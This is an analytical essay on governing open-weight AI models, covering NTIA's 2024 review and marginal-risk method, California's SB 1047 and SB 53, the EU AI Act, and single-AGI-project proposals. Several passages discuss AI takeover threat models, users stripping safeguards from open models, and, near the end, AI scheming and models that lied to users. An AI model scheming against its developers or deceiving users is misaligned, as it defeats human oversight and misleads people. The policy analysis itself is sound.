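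As expected, the comments generally split between groups most worried about AI takeover, which wanted to restrict dangerous models, and groups most worried about corporate power, which wanted openness. But MIRI and CDT disagreed more about future models than about those that existed in March 2024. The Future Society had both worries, and wanted thresholds that would not drive out competitors. CDT worried mostly about power over markets and speech, so its argument for open weights does not depend on anyone using AI to stage a coup.

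The companies' views are less informative because they closely matched their business interests. Databricks, which released an open model on the day the comment period closed, wanted open weights allowed even at the frontier. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in the open-model company Mistral, warned against claims of danger made by AI companies that wanted protection from competition.

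### The marginal-risk framework

Many of the commenters relied on a method for estimating how much harm an open release adds. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had published it in February 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Several of the method's developers also contributed to *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024), in which Stanford HAI urged NTIA to use it.

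The method has six steps. Here they are for one of the paper's own examples, the automated discovery of flaws in software, with some of the evidence that NTIA later gathered:

1. **Identify the threat.** Criminals use an open model to find flaws in other people's software and break in.
2. **Assess the existing risk.** Criminals can already find flaws without open models. Free hacking tools such as Metasploit are available online, and some closed models can help too.
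3. **Assess the existing defenses.** Software companies search their own code with similar tools, pay outsiders who report flaws, and send out patches.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In 2024 there was little. NTIA noted that hackers might not think it worth the effort to rebuild their methods around open models, and expected more help with fraudulent emails than with new kinds of attack.
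5. **Consider new defenses.** Defenders can use the open model as well, and can run it on their own computers without sending sensitive code to another company.
6. **State the assumptions.** The conclusion depends on defenders using the model at least as well as attackers do, and on people installing the patches.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low in this case, but the method does not always favor openness. They thought open image generators had already considerably worsened the problem of fake sexual images made without the subject's consent, and that this was hard to defend against.

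They also used the steps to explain why experts disagreed. Most of the studies they examined had skipped some steps, so two studies could reach opposite conclusions because each left out what the other considered. The 2023 biosecurity studies, for instance, had mostly neglected the second step by not checking what people could find without a model.

One obvious objection to this method is that it can measure only the risks of models that already exist. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risks from closed models, from older technology such as search engines, and from open models already in circulation. The last condition makes sense because a restriction cannot recall what people have already downloaded, but it means that the government has to judge a future release using evidence from past ones. NTIA admitted that its findings gave "relatively little insight"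 into future releases, and that evidence for a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model had been released.

The baseline also moves with each release, so a regulator who looks only at the risk added by the latest model could approve a series of releases whose combined risk nobody would have accepted at the start. For example, if each new open model raises the yearly chance of some attack by 0.2 percentage points, each release looks minor compared with the models already available, but ten releases raise the chance by 2 points. NTIA did warn that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another.

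The method is still useful because it exposes weak evidence, and a forecaster can use the same six steps on a predicted model. MIRI's objection would then apply mainly to the fourth step, where the evidence would have to be a forecast. People who disagree about how capable the next models will be are likely to disagree about the answer.

### NTIA's decision

NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on July 30, 2024. It counted 332 public comments and concluded that the evidence showed neither that restrictions were warranted nor that they never would be. NTIA advised against restrictions, but its fact sheet (NTIA, 2024) limits that advice to "currently available systems".

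NTIA considered restricting the weights right away but thought this would slow research, including safety research, and might push investment abroad. It also rejected a hands-off policy, because the government would then learn too little about the dangers. It recommended that officials collect evidence about the models, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one. They could ban the publication of certain weights or take a measure unrelated to the model.

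An appendix shows how this might work for weapons. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard it is to get the materials. Suppose someone with a master's degree could do it using materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions. Under the sample grid, the government should then consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the law already controlled the supplier tightly, the government should do nothing. But if an average person could succeed despite those controls, the only option would be to restrict the models. NTIA offered this as an illustration and did not propose actual thresholds.

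The plan depended on a warning period, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". Closed models usually reach a new ability first, so officials could test them to see what open models would soon be able to do. The Center for AI Policy estimated that open models lagged by about a year and a half, while Stability AI, which publishes its models, pointed to cases of eight to ten months. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, thought that rising costs and greater secrecy might lengthen the lag.

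A lead time of months is short for a government to find a danger, agree on a response and possibly pass a law. A week before NTIA published its advice, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which it described as competitive with the best closed models. NTIA conceded that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

NTIA dealt with AI takeover mainly in an endnote, even though the executive order had named evasion of human control as one of its three dangers. It called takeover "as-yet speculative" because AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own. That was true in 2024, but agents have since become far more capable, so this reason for setting the question aside no longer holds. In the same endnote, NTIA acknowledged that users of an open model can remove its safeguards and give it more permissions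 than its developer intended, which MIRI would have seen as a reason to plan ahead.

Groups that favored openness had more reason to be pleased. NTIA accepted that open weights take some market control away from a few large developers, although it doubted that they change competition at the frontier. Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* welcomed the focus on marginal risk and asked for more money and support for open-source developers.

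### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

NTIA also observed that the most effective way to reduce a risk often has little to do with the weights. A better email filter stops fraudulent messages no matter which model wrote them, and controls on dangerous materials work whether a terrorist got the instructions from an open model, a closed model or a book.

OpenAI had made a similar argument in its comment. It expected the abilities of the best models to spread widely eventually, whatever any one company did, because algorithms improve and computing power becomes easier to get. It therefore wanted society to prepare, and on this view holding back a dangerous model is useful mainly because it gives defenders time to do so. Companies that run power grids and other critical infrastructure could get early access to new models and use them to fix their systems. Firms that make DNA to order could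 screen orders for dangerous sequences, and public health agencies could get better at spotting new outbreaks.

Kapoor took the argument further with Arvind Narayanan, another contributor to the marginal-risk paper, in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI. They argue that nonproliferation becomes harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, so governments would need increasingly intrusive controls. They also argue that it makes society brittle, because people who rely on restricting access to a model may have no other protection when it leaks. Finally, they argue that it leaves fewer companies in control of AI, which creates single points of failure and concentrates power.

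They also doubt that a model can be made safe against misuse, since the model often lacks the context to recognize misuse. A request for a persuasive email to a company's employees could come from its marketing department or from a thief. The email system that receives the message can check who sent it and where its links lead, so it is a better place for the defense.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about concentrated power mainly as a cost of trying to prevent other harms, and coups are not their main concern. They regard AI takeover as a speculative risk because they expect people to adopt AI gradually, over decades, and to keep control of it through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. If they are right, society will have time to find weaknesses and repair them.

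Someone who expects AI to improve very quickly has less reason to trust in resilience. Email filters and DNA screening would do little against an AI system that could find ways around them faster than people could fix them. Resilience also works better against hacking than against pandemics, because vaccines take much longer to develop than software patches. Someone who fears a coup would want to know how these defenses would stop a company or president with exclusive access to the best AI. Resilience in the wider sense, including a free press and strong democratic institutions, would help, but the essay does not treat a coup as the central danger.

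Even so, most of these measures, such as screening DNA orders, are worth having on any of the three views. The dispute is over whether these defenses can replace limits on access or only delay the need for them.

### From monitoring to promotion

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, less than six months after NTIA issued its monitoring plan. The government does not appear to have built the system of risk indicators and thresholds that the plan proposed.

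One week before the revocation, the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The exemption was a concession to openness, because export controls were among the restrictions the coalition had feared. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May.

Some government testing continued. NTIA had counted on the government's AI Safety Institute to examine leading models before and after release. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in September the center published an evaluation of DeepSeek's open models. This was the kind of evidence NTIA had wanted, but the center used it to compare Chinese models with American ones rather than to measure them against a threshold for restricting open weights.

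*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, favored open models. It left developers to choose between open and closed release, but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. The plan's reasons were mostly practical. Startups can build on an open model without depending on one supplier, businesses and agencies can use it without sending sensitive data to another company, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. The plan also said American open models would have strategic value if they became the standard around the world.

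To encourage this, the plan called for giving researchers and startups better access to computing power. It also gave NTIA the new job of bringing companies and other interested groups together and helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. A year earlier, NTIA had proposed monitoring those models for reasons to restrict them.

The plan kept a few of the precautions that commenters had asked for. It directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, and it called for federally funded research institutions to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. But it supported open weights chiefly to help American business and compete with China, and the risks of an AI takeover or a coup played little part in its argument. Concern about China could also lead to restrictions, and by 2026 there was talk of banning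 Chinese models.

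## California's SB 1047 and the developers of open models

While NTIA was collecting comments, California legislators were considering a narrower question, whether a developer that publishes a model should be held responsible for what other people do with it. State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The legislature passed a heavily amended version at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

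### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final text of SB 1047, covered a new model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as many operations, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the dollar threshold would have risen only with inflation.

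SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft, set up a way to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The plan had to describe how the developer would test the model and its modified copies for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and when the developer would order a shutdown. The bill also required the developer to publish the plan, except for trade secrets and details that would endanger the public, and to get an outside audit every year from 2026. It barred developers from punishing employees who reported dangers to the state.

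After training, the developer had to assess the model and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it internally except for training, testing and legal compliance. The limit on internal use matters because a takeover or a coup could begin with an unreleased model.

Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from two other causes: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and models that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The second of these is the closest the bill came to covering AI takeover. The definition also included other harms of similar gravity.

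SB 1047 did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), Wiener said he wanted to target marginal risk, as researchers at Stanford and Princeton had recommended. Only the attorney general could sue a developer under the safety rules, and the attorney general could seek penalties only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

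The February text of the shutdown requirement defined a full shutdown as stopping all copies on every computer in the possession of "a person", without making clear which person. This confusion led many open-source developers to fear they would have to build a remote kill switch into their models. Wiener replied in May that the duty ended once a model left its developer's possession, and the final text applied it only to copies the developer controlled.

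### A stranger retrains a published model

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations for $200 million and publishes the weights. A stranger spends $5,000 on further training to remove the model's safeguards, then uses it to attack a power grid, causing $600 million of damage. The stranger has committed a crime with or without SB 1047, but under the bill the company might be liable too.

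The first version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), would have extended a developer's duties to every modified copy of its model, however extensive the changes. Unless the developer could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities, it would have had to put in place reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from causing critical harm with the model or a derivative. Only an entirely independently trained model did not count as a derivative. Even if a rival took the weights and trained them for longer than the developer had, the developer would still have had to guard against harm from the resulting model.

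By early June, amendments had shifted responsibility to whoever did the fine-tuning if it used more than 25 percent of the original computation, which in this example is 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that this was the right principle because below this limit the original developer had done most of the work. The Assembly committee then replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and in August Wiener added a condition that the fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million.

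The table shows who would have had the safety duties for the retrained model. It uses the 2024 price given in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, roughly $100 million for 10²⁶ operations.

| What the stranger spends on retraining | February 2024 | Early June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Original developer | Original developer | Original developer |
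| $35 million (3.5 × 10²⁵ operations) | Original developer | Original developer | Stranger |
| $60 million (6 × 10²⁵ operations) | Original developer | Stranger | Stranger |

The final text of SB 1047 required someone fine-tuning another developer's model to pass two thresholds, 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million in computing costs. Summaries such as Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) gave $10 million as the dividing line. At 2024 prices, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $30 million, so the $10 million threshold would have made no difference until computing prices fell by about two-thirds.

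The final text also appears to contain a drafting error. Its clause on lightly retrained copies covers those whose fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million, so read literally it excludes the $5,000 copy, as the company's lawyers would surely have pointed out. Under the intended rule, as Axios described it, the original developer stayed liable for cheaper modifications.

Even so, the company would have been liable only if the attorney general showed that it had failed to take reasonable care and that its model caused or materially enabled the attack. On the second condition, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the developer would not be responsible if the attacker could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch and got no help from the published one. If the company lost, it would have faced a penalty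 of up to $20 million (10 percent of the cost of computation) for a first violation, and damages that could have been much larger.

The Assembly committee itself doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of a model that others were free to retrain so heavily. It cited leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4's training used 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, while OpenAI's guidance implied that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens could start to change a model's behavior. The bill made the original developer responsible for changes far larger than those needed to alter a model's behavior. The committee's remedy was to let regulators adjust the threshold as evidence came in. The later change from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care" probably helped developers more, since it did not require them to guarantee safety.

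### The sponsors and their reasons

The bill's most important sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Calvin's employer. Its head, computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, saw an 80 percent chance that powerful AI would threaten humanity's existence in the coming years, according to Understanding AI. Another sponsor, the youth-led group Encode Justice, stressed that the bill applied to models that didn't yet exist in public and would cost at least $100 million.

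The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, fits the expected pattern less well. It belongs to a movement that campaigns for guaranteed incomes and against monopoly power, and parts of the bill suited those aims. The bill would have started work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and startups, if the legislature later provided the money. It would also have given the public some insight into what the largest companies were doing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund itself said the bill would help level the playing field for academics and startups.

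Supporters also pointed out that the companies had already promised to do much of this. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* noted that seven leading AI companies, including Meta and OpenAI, had voluntarily promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models before release. Wiener expected competition to tempt companies to cut corners, so he wanted to make such promises binding. He said he had rejected three harsher ideas: state licenses for frontier models, automatic liability for harm, and lawsuits by members of the public.

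Some supporters wanted a stricter bill. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, wanted to remove the $500 million damage threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes. It argued that a model able to help attack critical infrastructure needed precautions regardless of how much the damage would likely cost.

### The opposition

In August 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener that they shared the goal of responsible AI but feared the bill would harm the open-source community. Hugging Face hosts many open models, and EleutherAI had long favored openness.

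After the bill passed, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked Newsom to consider the serious harm the bill might do to open source. In a passage quoted in LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill*, Mozilla also compared AI with the early internet, which had become closed and consolidated in the hands of a few large companies, and feared that SB 1047 would make this worse.

Jeremy Howard, whose 2023 essay had warned against licensing, objected to how the bill worked. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), from his research lab Answer.AI, argued that the bill's effect would be very different from what Wiener intended. Howard wanted lawmakers to distinguish releasing a model's weights from deploying the model in a product, and to regulate deployment. This would not satisfy someone who fears misuse by terrorists, because a terrorist who has the weights can run the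 model without the product.

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that August that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee. She also thought the shutdown requirement would deter people from building on open models, because they might fear that someone would delete the program they depended on. By then the amended bill required shutdown only for copies under the developer's control, so this objection was largely out of date. Andreessen Horowitz, a prominent opponent of the bill, had invested in Li's startup.

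Yann LeCun, then at Meta, called existential risk from AI an illusion promoted by a few think tanks and warned that regulating research and development would be disastrous. If he was right about the risk, most of the sponsors' case for the bill failed, and there was little point in arguing over its thresholds.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, another critic, warned in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that SB 1047 might lead developers to incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California. Meta had recently withheld some models from Europe because of the rules there.

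Whether a company released its model weights did not predict its position on SB 1047. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Meta opposed the bill, as did Google and OpenAI, which kept their best weights private. Anthropic, another closed developer, cautiously supported it, as did Elon Musk.

### Would it have ended open release?

SB 1047 would not have banned open weights, and it would not have applied to any open model available at the time. Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest of them, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold. A hobbyist who fine-tuned a model at home would have had no duties under any version of the bill.

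The effect on later models is harder to judge. The bill's final text prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. Anyone can remove a published model's safeguards, so a developer would probably have had to keep a model closed if tests showed that, without safeguards, it could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped such a release, the release deserved to be stopped.

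Most models would probably fall between the obviously harmless and the obviously dangerous. Understanding AI argued against the bill by comparing models to trucks. A truck can carry a bomb, but a law requiring manufacturers to certify that no truck ever would might end truck production. A language model might similarly help with a $500 million cyberattack while preventing far more damage by finding flaws for defenders. It was unclear whether a court would let Meta offset the harm with the damage prevented, so a cautious lawyer might advise against publishing the model.

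That analysis dates from July, before "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" in the bill. The change weakened the objection, because courts deciding what care is reasonable often weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. But no court had applied this standard to published weights, so developers would still have faced real uncertainty. The claim that SB 1047 would end open release misdescribed the bill, but it was a plausible prediction for very large models with certain dangerous abilities. The sponsors more or less wanted that outcome for the most dangerous models.

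### Would it have entrenched large firms?

The developer's duties applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model or passed the fine-tuning thresholds, and few startups come near either. A company that can pay for so much computing can also afford an audit, so the direct cost of compliance would not have kept many newcomers out. The bill required no license, so it avoided the gatekeeper that Howard feared. It did create a Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the thresholds, but it reserved one of the nine seats for the open-source community and barred members from having a financial interest in the companies they regulated.

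The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, gave a different reason for expecting the bill to entrench incumbents. It told the Assembly committee that the June version treated derivative models more leniently than new ones, so companies would build on incumbents' models rather than train their own. The claim had some basis in the text, but the final rules also exempted startups that trained their own models for less than $100 million from developers' duties, so building on an incumbent's model offered only a small advantage.

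The bill threatened competition mainly because it could discourage companies from releasing open models. At an event in July, Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that open-weight models let more small companies bring their ideas to market. If Meta had stopped publishing its largest models, those companies would have had to buy access from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Understanding AI predicted a market with strong closed models and much weaker open ones. Anyone who thinks the bill would not have deterred open releases therefore has little reason to think it would have entrenched any company.

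Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, which is weak evidence against the entrenchment claim. They stood to gain if the claim was true, but a company may dislike a rule that hurts it even if the rule hurts its rivals more. The amendments also removed some protection for small firms. The first version required developers that sold access to covered models to publish uniform prices, and prohibited anticompetitive conduct in setting them. Wiener dropped the pricing rule in August after startups as well as larger companies complained.

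The bill would have placed some checks on power inside the largest companies. It would have required published safety plans, audits and whistleblower protections, which are among the forms of outside inspection recommended by people who fear an AI-enabled coup. But the harms it listed were mostly attacks and accidents, and it would have been hard to apply any of them to a company quietly using its own AI to build political influence.

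### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to regulating models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticized the bill for applying strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do.

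Governor Gavin Newsom did not cite open weights or the power of large firms as a reason for his veto. But at a conference two weeks earlier, he had said he was worried about a chilling effect on the open-source community, so the campaign against the bill may well have influenced him. His stated objection, that the bill covered only the largest models, could even have led to a worse law for open developers, because many more of them work on small models.

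In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter to his readers, Andrew Ng celebrated the veto and said that open source had come closer to a major blow than many people realized. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said in a statement from his office that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Opponents had argued that his bill would concentrate power, but his objection to the veto was also about unaccountable power.

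### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, co-led by Li, to propose a better approach. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener based a new bill on their recommendations. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing the first one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls it much narrower than the first bill.

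The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers and revives the plan for CalCompute.

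SB 53 dropped most of the provisions that had frightened open developers. It has no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it does not make a developer pay damages when someone else misuses a modified copy. A large company that wants to publish frontier weights has to explain how it assessed the danger, but can then publish them. SB 53 also dropped the compulsory audits, so the state will learn about a company's risks largely from the company itself. This weakens the law for anyone who wants independent inspection of closed companies.

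Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, with the Secure AI Project replacing the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). Anthropic endorsed the bill before the vote. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called the new law a positive step. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face do not appear to have repeated their joint campaign. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the federal government should set the rules, and warned again that regulating how companies develop AI would entrench the biggest ones. That warning had less support in the bill's text than it had in 2024, because SB 53 imposed no liability for modified copies and set a revenue threshold of $500 million.

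### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, eases some duties for developers who release their models openly. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for the businesses that build on their models. They are exempt from this requirement if they publish the weights and architecture under a free and open license, but they must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model does not qualify for the exemption if its license restricts commercial use or requires very large users to pay.

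The EU AI Act's exemption for open models ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the weights are public. Llama 3.1 405B was well above this threshold, though SB 1047 would not have covered it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who retrains a model generally becomes responsible for it only after using a third of the original computation, which is similar to how California's final bill treated modified copies.

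Hugging Face, EleutherAI, GitHub and Creative Commons lobbied in 2023 for the EU's AI Act to place lighter rules on open-source developers. That autumn the French, German and Italian governments tried to replace the Act's binding rules for the most general models with a code of conduct, and the French company Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, pressed for light regulation. The Future of Life Institute campaigned for binding rules. Each side got part of what it wanted, because the Act exempts smaller open models from most of the paperwork but holds the largest ones to the same safety duties as closed models.

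## Proposals for a single AGI project

California and the European Union have set rules for frontier developers but haven't limited how many there can be. Other people have proposed replacing the competing companies with a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some of them fear an AI takeover and want one careful project instead of several hurried ones. Others mainly fear that China will build AGI first, and want the United States to pool its resources.

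### An international monopoly

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that governments create one institution to develop advanced AI and outlaw such work everywhere else. They argued that an AI system might gain dangerous abilities during training, so inspecting it afterward could be too late. They thought overseers would have to be able to stop a training run in progress, and that this required a single, closely watched facility.

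Member countries would order cloud computing companies to refuse any training run above a set size. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ operations. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released nine months after the paper, took 38 times as much. Members would lower the limit as algorithms improved, track advanced chips, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, would remain legal.

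MAGIC's researchers would start by trying to match the abilities of existing models using designs they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to stronger systems. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work on computers cut off from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. Member countries would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medicines.

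Hausenloy and colleagues say much less about controlling MAGIC itself. They want wide membership, but admit that security may require keeping most members out of the most advanced research. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that also recommends MAGIC, presents it as a way to bring dangerous AI under democratic oversight. It also proposes that MAGIC help prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally. An organization that had the only advanced AI and also helped police everyone else would be very hard to resist if its leaders or strongest members misused it. Hausenloy and colleagues don't explain who would stop such misuse, and they deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to the plan.

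Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three designers, worked at Connor Leahy's company Conjecture and went on to lead the campaign group ControlAI. In October 2024 ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent human extinction that begins with a 20-year ban on superintelligence and includes a joint international laboratory. Like MAGIC, the laboratory is mainly meant to let people develop AI without a race.

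### A national project to beat China

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that private companies could not protect their secrets from Chinese spies.

Aschenbrenner also used arguments from both sides of the debate about AI risk. He thought a comfortable lead over China would let American researchers slow down for alignment work when it mattered most. He also thought it would be dangerous to leave superintelligence to a company's chief executive, because the government at least has a chain of command and constitutional checks. Hadshar and Davidson share his fear of unaccountable power but draw the opposite conclusion, because they worry about what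 a president could do with the only AGI project.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It wanted the government to sign long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Such contracts could leave several companies training their own frontier models, so the program would not necessarily centralize AGI development in a single project.

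MAGIC is meant to end the race to AGI, while the commission wanted to win it. Someone who fears AI takeover could therefore support MAGIC and consider the commission's plan one of the worst things a government could do.

### What changes when several projects become one

In a December 2024 note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson examine plans to merge the Western AGI projects, or to close all but the leading one. They assume that only the United States and China have serious contenders, so "Western" in practice means American. They consider how a merger would affect racing among Western projects, racing with China, the security of model weights and the concentration of power.

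A single project would have no Western rivals, which would ease the pressure to neglect safety. The effect might be small, because regulation could also ease that pressure, and teams inside the project could still compete with one another. A merger would also end a useful kind of competition, because customers could no longer choose the safer product. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project would reduce racing among Western projects, though perhaps not by much.

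They cannot tell whether a merger would make the race with China better or worse. Pooling the West's computing power could speed up American development, which might reduce racing because a longer lead would make it easier to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or by trying to slow the United States down, for instance with a blockade of Taiwan. A central project might also be slow and bureaucratic. If politicians had created it to beat China, they would find it harder to justify a pause, however long the lead.

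The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend than several, and it could draw on the government's best protection. However, it would be a more attractive target, and China might start trying to steal its weights earlier, before the defenses were ready. It might also employ many more people than the companies it replaced. In the authors' example, three labs with 100 employees each become one project with 1,000, any of whom could be a spy. They think a merger would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to overcome better defenses and would have a stronger motive to try.

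Hadshar and Davidson are confident only about the direction of the last effect. A merger would concentrate power, because it would remove the rivals who have both the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. Without competitors, the project would also have less reason to sell its best AI to the public. It would work more closely with the White House, since a president can give more attention to one project than to five.

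Congress could limit the project's power with rules, for example by forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in media companies. But a monopoly could ignore such rules without losing anything unless someone enforced them, while a company with rivals loses customers if it withholds a good product. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would clearly stop a central project from ignoring the checks on it once it had enormous power.

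Their best guess is that centralization is probably net bad because of power concentration, though they call this very uncertain. They are more confident that nobody should feel sure centralization would be good. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

Some people support a central project because they think one is inevitable and should be planned early. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it is inevitable. Training costs may rise until only a few companies can afford them, but more than one could remain. If AGI cost $100 billion to build and the market for it were worth $250 billion, two companies could each build it, take half the market and make a profit of $25 billion each. Governments could also supervise several contractors, as they do in defense.

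### Would one project make a takeover less likely?

This conclusion depends heavily on the claim that centralizing would not much reduce the risk of AI takeover. Hadshar and Davidson argue that centralizing would probably worsen racing with China, and that governments could probably regulate racing among Western companies. Readers of Forethought's note on the forum LessWrong raised several objections that these reasons don't fully address.

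One reader argued that each additional project is another gamble, even if nobody is racing, which is the reasoning behind the formula given earlier. One of the note's authors replied that one good project might save everyone. It could solve alignment and share the solution, publish convincing evidence that ordinary training produces power-seeking AI, or show that safe development can be profitable. The author would rather have five projects, two of which solve alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

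Whether five projects are better depends on what happens to the three that fail. The reader thought that an aligned AI with a three-month lead would not help much, because killing or blackmailing people is easier than protecting them. The reader also doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors. The author conceded that the balance might reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. In a later exchange, after companies had released models that lied to users, the author was more worried about racing and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

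The disagreement about security is partly about how the risk of theft adds up across projects. The same reader imagined that a thief has a 50 percent chance of breaking into a central project, but only a 33 percent chance with each of three smaller ones, because the thief's effort is divided. The chance that at least one of the three loses its weights is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 percent. To lower that to 50 percent, each project would have to keep its own risk to about 21 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that several projects may each have to be much more secure than a single project for the overall risk of theft to be the same.

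The author answered that several projects don't have to be as secure as a single one, as long as each is secure enough. The author expected that the US government could protect between two and five projects against most attacks by foreign states, and perhaps against the most determined ones. This is plausible, but it relies on the government protecting five companies when it would have a stronger reason to protect its own project.

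Another reader pointed out that the note compares projects at the same date, although the danger depends on what the models can do. A central project with more resources would reach each level of ability sooner, but at any given level its models would be equally worth stealing and better guarded. An author replied that the decision to centralize would persuade China that AGI was worth almost any effort to steal. That reply applies to a government publicly racing China, but less clearly to one that centralized to make AI safe, a motive the author thought much less likely.

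The objection about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others, may be the most important. A central project that saw early signs of scheming could stop and study them before building anything stronger. A company with rivals a few months behind would find this much harder, and a regulator might have too few technical experts to order it to stop. An author agreed that one project is easier to stop than many, but argued that several labs are more likely to find evidence of scheming, and that strong evidence would make all of them more careful.

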